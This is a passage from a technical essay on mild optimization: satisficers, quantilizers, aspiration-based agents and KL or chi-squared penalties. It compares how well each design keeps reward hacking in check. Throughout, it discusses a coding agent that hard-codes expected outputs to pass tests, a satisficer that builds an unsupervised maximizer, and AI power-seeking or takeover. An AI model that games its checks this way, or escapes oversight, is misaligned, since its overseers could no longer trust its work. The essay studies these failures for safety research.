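Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success has a higher expected utility than one with a 0.999 probability, so the AI will keep using energy as long as this makes success slightly more probable. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars adds anything to the probability that at least one car is pink, that is the best plan. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a milder symptom, in which an agent with a bounded utility obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

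A pass/fail verifier is a capped utility. It gives a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, so a policy's average reward is the probability that the verifier accepts its output. Reinforcement learning raises that probability without treating any pass rate as good enough, so a policy that passes 99% of the time can still be pushed towards 100%.

In the coding example, the cap gives a successful exploit the same score as successful honest work, but an agent choosing between them compares how likely each is to succeed. Suppose that on a harder task an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while writing the expected outputs into the program passes 99% of the time. An agent that maximizes the capped score will cheat, because cheating is more reliable.

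Pass/fail rewards also direct training towards the tasks where cheating matters most. Methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task, so a task that every attempt passes provides no training signal. If a task has no honest solution, perhaps because its tests contain a mistake, training can reinforce only exploits, because nothing else passes.

### A threshold on the expected score

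One can instead let the AI carry out any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95. The AI then doesn't need to raise expected utility any further, so painting one car and stopping is an acceptable plan. But according to Arbital, the rule doesn't exclude extremely optimized plans, since a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success is also above 0.95.

A high threshold may even rule out the mild plan and leave the extreme one. On the harder coding task, a threshold of 0.95 excludes honest work, which passes 60% of the time, and admits the exploit. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 admits both, but the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer honest work.

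A threshold on the expected score also permits gambles that a cap on the score would rule out. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines a plan with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none. The plan yields 10 paperclips on average, so an agent that requires an expected 9 accepts it. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips capped at 9 values this plan at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather make nine paperclips.

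Another commenter objects that a satisficing agent isn't well defined, because nothing determines what it does when it has two ways of meeting its goal. Maximizers can face ties too, but a reply in the same thread notes that they rarely find several strategies exactly balanced. Because a satisficer with an easy target faces ties all the time, its safety depends mostly on how it chooses among the options that qualify, which the threshold doesn't determine.

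### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

A satisficer can often meet its threshold by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong argues that because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, a maximizer yields at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. So if a satisficer has some strategy that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer, which is easier if the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have programmed an exceptionally good ban on such moves.

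The inequality shows only that the agent may become a maximizer. Several commenters point out that a satisficer whose expected utility is already over the threshold has no reason to change, but one of them gives an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she turns those down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

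The example works because Sally makes a new decision at each step. If she could commit to a strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and reach her target without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded from this that a satisficer that can commit in advance would often behave like a maximizer anyway. One reply was that Sally would do so only when nothing less reaches the target, and could use her original tie-breaking rule the rest of the time. That seems right, and it suggests that the danger is greatest when the target is hard to reach.

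Preventing an agent from editing its own code wouldn't remove the problem, because it could build a separate maximizer. One commenter worries that a satisficer could create helpers that gather resources for it and continue unsupervised after it is satisfied. A coding agent could build a maximizer with ordinary programming, such as a script that searches for any input that makes the tests pass. The problem is also hard to patch. If designers require that expected utility never fall below the threshold in future, another commenter expects the agent to blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the threshold, because then no new information could lower its estimate.

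Arbital calls a way of making decisions reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of building another agent that uses it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, since a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer. Full self-modification is the most dramatic case, but the same problem arises within ordinary reasoning. At many steps, an agent could take the highest-ranked candidate as easily as a random good one, since either would be good enough.

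Arbital considers the quantilizer an improvement because it does not accept becoming a maximizer as readily as a satisficer does, although *Embedded Agency* expresses more doubt about this. Limiting an agent's effort is not a safeguard either, since a sufficiently capable human who wants to avoid work might build an AI to do it, which takes only limited effort. Arbital would therefore count the optimization done by anything the agent builds towards the agent's own total, so that handing a task to a hard optimizer could never qualify as mild optimization.

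### Satisficers and power-seeking

A satisficer could also break ties by choosing at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) analyzes mathematically whether this makes a satisficer less inclined to gain power. The paper defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all outcomes whose expected utility is at least some threshold t.

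Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in the four orders where a fruit is worth 10 and dies in the other two. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In the two orders where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, it accepts death and one fruit, and picks each half the time.

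The theorem generalizes this count. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of death. The values of any utility function can be reassigned among the outcomes in many ways, and at least n times as many of these reassignments make the satisficer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Staying alive and acquiring resources keep more outcomes available, so most goals favour them in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for maximizers, best-of-k sampling, quantilizers and even agents that minimize utility.

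The result doesn't seem to depend on optimization pressure, because so many different agents behave alike. In the Pac-Man example, the maximizer and the satisficer both survive in two thirds of cases on average. An agent that picked an outcome at random would too, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Optimizing less hard cannot remove this kind of tendency. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a satisficer would seek power as effectively or as ruthlessly as a maximizer.

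The results depend heavily on their assumptions. "Most goals" gives equal weight to every reassignment of utilities, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. The results also assume that the set of outcomes is finite and that the agent is retargetable, meaning that a change in its goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli say that the results are not concerning if the AI's aims match human interests, or if it isn't retargetable. Their satisficer, like their quantilizer and best-of-k sampler, treats all available outcomes as equally likely before taking utility into account. As with quantilizers, sampling from human behaviour avoids this assumption.

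### Sampling until something passes

This is the appeal of the third design, which draws attempts from the reference policy one at a time and returns the first that reaches the threshold. The result is a random sample of the reference policy's passing behaviour. The design is therefore equivalent to a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, and it divides the probability of each passing behaviour by that rate.

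In the coding example, honest solutions make up 20% of attempts and exploits 0.01%. With a threshold of 1, 20.01% of attempts are accepted, and exploits make up 0.01/20.01, or 0.05%, of those. This matches the best result from any quantilizer setting, and the designers didn't need to know q to get it, because they only had to ask for a program that passes the tests.

The weakness appears when the task gets harder. Suppose the exploit stays at 0.01% of attempts while honest solutions become rarer:

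| Honest solutions among attempts | Exploits among accepted results | Amplification factor | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 909 | 909 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| None | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On an impossible task, the satisficer returns an exploit every time, as a maximizer would. Designers who fix q know the ceiling on amplification in advance, but if they fix the threshold instead, the ceiling depends on the difficulty of the task, which they may not know. They can also make a task impossible by accident. If they raise the threshold on the original task to 1.2, hoping for especially good programs, only the exploit qualifies.

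Limiting the number of attempts restores the ceiling on how often the agent returns the exploit. If the agent gives up after 100 attempts, it returns the exploit at most 1% of the time, as with best-of-100, however hard the task is. But it also leaves more tasks unfinished. When only one attempt in a thousand produces an honest solution, the agent gives up about 90% of the time.

Even a few impossible tasks can account for most of the exploits. Suppose 5% of a company's tasks have no honest solution and the rest are like the original example. With unlimited attempts, the agent returns exploits on about 5% of all tasks, and 99% of those exploits come from the impossible ones. With a limit of 100 attempts, it returns exploits on about 0.1% of tasks. A high number of attempts is also a warning sign. In this mixture, about one in 2,000 programs that pass on the first attempt is an exploit, whereas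 a program that first passes on the hundredth attempt is almost certainly one.

These figures are calculated as if each attempt were an independent draw from an unchanged reference policy. But coding agents usually read error messages and revise their work, so later attempts depend on earlier failures. After 50 failures, an agent may be much more likely to try an exploit than it was at the start. Gui's study is consistent with this, since its coding agents moved from one shortcut to another mostly on hard tasks. However, Gui didn't test whether agents that sample until something passes turn to exploits when no honest solution exists.

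### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

Satisficers can drift towards maximization because a target such as "at least 9 paperclips" has no upper limit. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests giving the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range. Armstrong objects that the agent still maximizes utility, but with a bounded utility function.

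Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators have developed the two-sided idea into an algorithm. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), the user names several measurable quantities and a range of acceptable values, called an aspiration. For example, the user might ask for 10 pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent must make the expected totals fall within this range, and it never combines the quantities into a single score.

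With only one quantity, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. For each available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach afterwards.
2. It chooses an action freely, by whatever criteria its designers like, and adjusts its target to the nearest total that this action can reach.
3. If the adjusted target is too low, it also picks an action that leads to a higher total, or the reverse if it is too high. It then randomizes between the two so that the average is right, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
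4. It acts, observes what happens, carries the remaining target forward and repeats the process.

Suppose an agent must deliver 10 tonnes of gravel on average. It can send a small lorry, which carries up to 8 tonnes, or a large one, which the depot always loads with 12 to 20. If it freely chooses the small lorry, its target for that lorry drops to 8. To bring the average back to 10, it tosses a coin between sending the small lorry with 8 tonnes and the large one with 12. It never needs to send the large lorry with a full 20 tonnes, which a satisficer that must deliver at least 10 could do every time.

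With several quantities, the agent replaces the lowest and highest totals with the results of a few extreme plans, one more than the number of quantities. The mixtures of these plans form a triangle for two quantities and a higher-dimensional equivalent for more, and the agent keeps its target inside this shape at every step. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets the aspiration if the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, the agent's model of it is correct, and the aspiration is achievable at the start. The computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions between states.

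Most of the hoped-for safety comes from the second step, where the agent is free to choose how to meet its aspiration. A maximizer usually has one best action, but an agent with an aspiration has many acceptable ones and can choose cautiously among them. One suggested criterion is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future highly unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. Another is to stay close to a default policy learned from humans. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any measure based on these criteria, since that would bring back the extreme behaviour they want to avoid. They recommend using the measures only to bias a random choice, arguing that "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

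The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so individual outcomes can still be far from it. If the gravel has to cross the bridge from the earlier example, which can bear 10 tonnes, half of the deliveries overload it. An agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial average temperature could hit its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The user can limit the probability of a particular bad event, and the algorithm will stay within that limit, but this only helps against events that someone has thought of.

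The coding agent can reach an expected score of exactly 1 by solving every task honestly, or by using the exploit on two thirds of the tasks and failing the rest (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). Both policies meet the aspiration equally well, so whether the agent uses the exploit depends on the criteria for choosing between them. For avoiding exploits, staying near a trusted default policy seems more promising than an upper limit on the score.

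The published tests don't establish whether the design is safer. Dima and colleagues ran simulations in small random environments to see how many candidate plans the agent must work out before it has enough extreme ones. This number seemed to grow in proportion to how many quantities there were, which suggests that the method is computationally practical. Their preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest that an agent could learn the extreme plans and their expected totals by reinforcement learning instead of calculating them. The project's researchers have so far set aside the question of what happens when such an agent gets another agent to maximize something for it.

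### Satisficing alignment for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models while they generate text. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires other rewards, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level on average. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens (pieces of text), estimates how each would affect the rewards of the finished answer, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. A secondary reward gets zero weight in this adjustment when the answer already meets its threshold.

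The evidence for thresholds comes from a small experiment. The researchers sorted answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B-β, by the score a reward model gave them for harmlessness, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless. This suggests that raising the score far above −12 gains little.

They then compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, on three tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. They set each threshold so that GPT-4 would rate the answers at least as good as a baseline's half of the time on the secondary criterion:

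| Task | Maximized | Held to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answering sensitive questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Assistant dialogue | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarizing posts | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's on sensitive questions and about 10% higher in the dialogue task. MOD did better on the secondary criteria, as expected of a method that keeps optimizing them. GPT-4 was used both to choose the thresholds and to judge the results, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

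SITAlign's more basic limitation for preventing exploits is that it relaxes the pressure only on the secondary rewards and still maximizes the main one. An answer that wrongly gets a high score from the helpfulness model is therefore as attractive as before. SITAlign does subtract a KL penalty from the main reward, but that restraint is separate from satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing can reduce overoptimization.

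### Satiating an AI's cheap preferences

A 2026 proposal changes the agent's circumstances rather than its decision rule. Training may give an AI preferences its developers never intended, some of which would take few resources to satisfy. For instance, if it wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one. They can even calculate the training update that score would produce without applying it to the deployed model. Developers would find out what the AI wants by offering it real choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. They would then give it nearly everything it wants on every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

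The harder coding task shows how this could discourage exploits. Honest work passes 60% of the time and the exploit passes 99% of the time. Suppose the AI cares only about reward and gets none if developers catch it cheating. With an ordinary pass/fail reward, it gains from cheating unless the probability of getting caught is above 39%. Now suppose developers instead give 0.95 for any attempt in which they find no cheating, plus 0.05 for a pass. Honest work then earns 0.98 on average and an undetected exploit earns 0.9995, so a detection rate of 2% is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The AI still maximizes its expected reward, but an undetected exploit adds only about 0.02, while getting caught forfeits the entire reward.

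The proposal has many drawbacks. An AI that is sure of most of its reward may try less hard. Developers have to learn its preferences accurately, and it has to believe that they will keep their promise. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two runs it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose.

Satiation could also make a worse motive dominant. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for long-term power, satisfying the desire for reward leaves the desire for power as the stronger motive. If the AI becomes far more powerful than humanity, it may be confident enough of taking control that a guaranteed reward no longer deters it from trying.

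Further training might restore the lost effort, but training an AI to work hard for a bonus of 0.05 may teach it to care about the bonus as much as it once cared about the whole reward. It would then no longer be satiated.

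## KL penalties toward a reference policy

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling choose among the outputs of a fixed model, whereas a KL penalty applies earlier, while reinforcement learning is changing the model. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the proxy score comes from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

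### The objective and its optimum

Let D(a) be the probability of behaviour a under the reference policy, π(a) its probability under the policy in training, and r(a) its proxy score. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)).

The first sum is the average proxy score and the second is the KL divergence, which is weighted by β. With β = 0.25, an extra nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than 0.25.

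The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π\*(a) = D(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/D(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective makes D cancel and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

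With β = 0.25, the weight of the coding agent's failures stays the same, while the weight of honest solutions grows by a factor of e⁴ (about 55) and that of the exploit by a factor of e⁶ (about 403). After normalization, the exploit makes up 0.34% of attempts.

| β | Honest solution | Exploit | Fails the tests | Average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.03% | 59.5% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
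| 0.25 | 92.9% | 0.34% | 6.8% | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.15 | 98.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.02% | 1.03 | 1.88 |
| 0.05 | 8.3% | 91.7% | under 0.01% | 1.46 | 8.29 |

With a KL penalty, the share of honest solutions peaks at about 98%, compared with 99.95% for the best quantilizer. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can discard every failure before it starts to favour the exploit over honest work. The KL optimum depends on the size of the scores, so a β low enough to eliminate failures also gives the exploit a large advantage over honest solutions.

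That advantage grows very quickly as β falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ratio between two outputs at the optimum is their ratio under the reference policy times exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores. Here the reference policy produces 1 exploit for every 2,000 honest solutions, and the exploit scores 0.5 more. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions at the optimum is therefore exp(0.5/β)/2,000, and exploits become more common than honest solutions when β falls below about 0.066.

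If a pass/fail verifier gives both the exploit and the legitimate solution a score of 1, the ratio of exploits to legitimate solutions stays at 1 to 2,000 for any positive β. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches sampling from the reference policy until something passes. With no penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that only cheats, so in theory even a tiny penalty helps to choose between them. The penalty helps much less on an impossible task, where only the exploit passes. On such a task, the optimum uses the exploit 0.5% of the time at β = 0.25 and 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

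Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the optimal policy's average reward exceeds the reference policy's by β times the sum of the two KL divergences between them, one in each direction. In the coding example with β = 0.25, the divergences are 1.27 and 1.66 nats, so the gain is 0.73. They also prove that the loss from training on a faulty reward instead of the ideal one increases as the reward errors grow and as β shrinks.

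### What a KL budget permits

Developers can also control the KL divergence itself, by capping it or by adjusting β until it reaches a target. Either method limits the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

Suppose an event has probability p under the reference policy. A policy that always produces the event, but otherwise changes nothing, makes each trajectory containing it 1/p times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/p). A limit of K nats therefore allows a policy to always produce any event whose reference probability is at least e^(−K). If an exploit has a reference probability of one in 10,000, a policy can always use it at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

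A smaller budget can still make the exploit common. If the agent uses it with probability x and keeps everything else in its original proportions, the divergence is

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

If the reference policy uses the exploit with probability p = 0.0001, a KL limit of 3.6 nats allows the trained policy to use it up to about 47% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling has the same divergence when no attempts tie, but it uses the exploit at most 1% of the time. The policy with the highest proxy score at 3.6 nats falls short of the 47% worst case because some of its divergence goes toward avoiding failures. It uses the exploit about 35% of the time.

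Making an exploit rarer under the reference policy offers little protection. A KL divergence of one nat from that policy can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 event to 16%, a one-in-a-million event to 9.5%, and a one-in-a-billion event to 5.9%. A quantilizer with the same divergence (q = 37%) makes each event at most 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

A fixed β guarantees a ceiling on amplification only if the rewards are bounded. At the optimum, no behaviour's amplification factor can exceed exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. In the coding example, R is 1.5, so the ceiling is 403 at β = 0.25 but more than 3 million at β = 0.1. The guarantee is useful only when β is fairly large compared with R.

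### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens without a limit. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and ask whether the error is heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

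Their main theorem is that if proxy scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of scores above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those outputs then contribute at least c to the average score. The divergence is at most about c/t times ln(1/P), where P is the reference probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

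A comparison of two invented score distributions makes the difference concrete. In one, the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. In the other it is e^(−t), which is a light tail. Setting c = 10 costs the following:

| Threshold t | Probability given to scores above t | Divergence with the heavy tail | Divergence with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
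| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the agent behaves exactly like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, but its average proxy score is at least 10, and c could have been a thousand instead. If the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes, because a policy this close to the reference can't have a very different average for any light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the optimum also fails, since Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum.

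The result can be the opposite when the errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, a weaker penalty is better because the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy has random errors only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have a light tail, but they are spread more widely than the true values, so almost every output with an extremely high proxy score has an ordinary true value and a large positive error.

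The same problem can arise without a KL penalty when an agent picks at random among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as some satisficers do. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the reference policy. The same would happen with a quantilizer as q shrinks toward zero. At a fixed q, however, Taylor's bound still holds if the reference policy's expected hidden cost is finite.

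Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model would score exceptionally highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

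These tests are reassuring about those two models but can't rule out rare strings with enormous scores, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light tails and independent errors together should also prevent overoptimization, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports it in learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad text.

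They don't claim that training would usually find the catastrophic policies, which are only one family among many with high scores. They consider the danger greater when developers hold the divergence to a fixed target. Once the score is very high, the agent can raise it further by trading the quality of its ordinary answers for more extreme exploits.

Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with a verifier that returns only pass or fail. But coding agents sometimes get unbounded rewards, such as the measured speed of a program, which o3 inflated in METR's example. Developers can cap the score, though a cap can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if its rewards were clipped.

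### When the reference policy only imitates a trusted one

Even a perfectly enforced KL limit keeps the agent close only to the reference policy. When developers trust the behaviour of human demonstrators, the reference policy is usually a model trained to predict them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may give no protection in a new situation.

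Training a model to predict humans makes KL(human‖model) small but can leave KL(model‖human) large. The model gives a reasonable probability to whatever humans do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the model matches humans except that 1% of the time it presses a button no human would ever press. KL(human‖model) is then only 0.01 nats. If an agent copies the model exactly, KL(agent‖model) is zero, but KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

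Even a good predictor can make such errors, because its data can't establish for certain what humans would do in new circumstances. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it.

According to the theorem, once an event happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum possible reward and has only a limited divergence from the ideal imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the agent's goal, the event and one technical quantity, but not on how long the agent keeps acting or on what the humans would have done.

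The proof pairs each program that predicts the humans' actions with a second program, which makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts that the humans will start maximizing reward. The second program is Δ bits longer. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the past data equally well, however much of it there is, so the imitator must give the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight as the first. An agent that wants to maximize reward can wait for the event and then do what the second program predicts.

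If the switch took 30 extra bits, for example, it would have a probability of about one in a billion under the imitator, and making it certain would add about 21 nats of KL divergence. This would be added only once, however long the agent then maximized. A limit of 4.6 nats would allow the agent to switch about a quarter of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1% has the same divergence, but if it chose a whole course of action at once, it would switch at most one time in ten million.

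More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which was also the reference policy. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, according to a sentiment classifier. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because either the agent found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They therefore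 built the policy so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of this budget at the start, because after a few empty turns the reference model also gave more empty turns a high probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more scored replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it only partly adopted the same strategy. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and rated the untrained model the better teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent.

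With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can make an event certain even if its probability under the reference policy is only about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a plausible guess about the training data. If they are right, the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from the reference policy that models it. The experiment also supports their advice to count divergence over a whole conversation instead of per token, since longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies as shorter ones.

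One step of the theoretical argument remains untested. The theorem relies on near-maximal reward being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple regardless of its reward. The experiment does show that an agent can redirect a language model to a simple behaviour with little KL divergence from the reference model, which then helps to sustain that behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. As long as the set contains the correct model, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the humans. Nobody knows how to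 compute such an imitator for a large model, and a crude version with only a few models might leave out the correct one.

Replacing KL divergence with a different measure doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, which is based on the difference between two probabilities, does worse even with a perfect reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that when this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference policy are those that maximize reward. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference policy would never take.

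### Penalizing unusual states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest using a different divergence and changing what it compares. KL penalties usually compare the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks almost the same as the reference policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state, or each combination of state and action.

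They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which averages the amplification factors instead of their logarithms. This makes it far more sensitive to rare behaviour. If the coding agent always used the exploit, its KL divergence would be 9.2 and its chi-squared divergence 9,999. If it always solved the task honestly, the values would be 1.6 and 4.

This choice comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. The standardized proxy equals ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a leftover error. The two policies' averages of this error can differ by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives

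true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better than the reference policy.

In the coding example, the correlation is 0.9993. For a policy that always solves the task honestly, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.9 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2.0. For a policy that always cheats, the bound and the actual result are both −0.5. Under the theory, the recommended weight on the square root of chi-squared is 0.015. The best policy under that penalty solves the task honestly 99.2% of the time and uses the exploit the other 0.8%.

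The recommended weight depends on the correlation, which designers have to estimate. As with HedgeTune, a sample without the exploit would mislead them, because the correlation in it would be exactly 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could drive faster. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the chatbot task, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. In the last task, the proxy gave a robot credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best-performing penalty weight;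 higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
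| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the first row. Comparing states produced most of the further improvement and made a large difference in the glucose task. The two comparisons are equivalent for the chatbot because it gives only one answer, but they would differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns.

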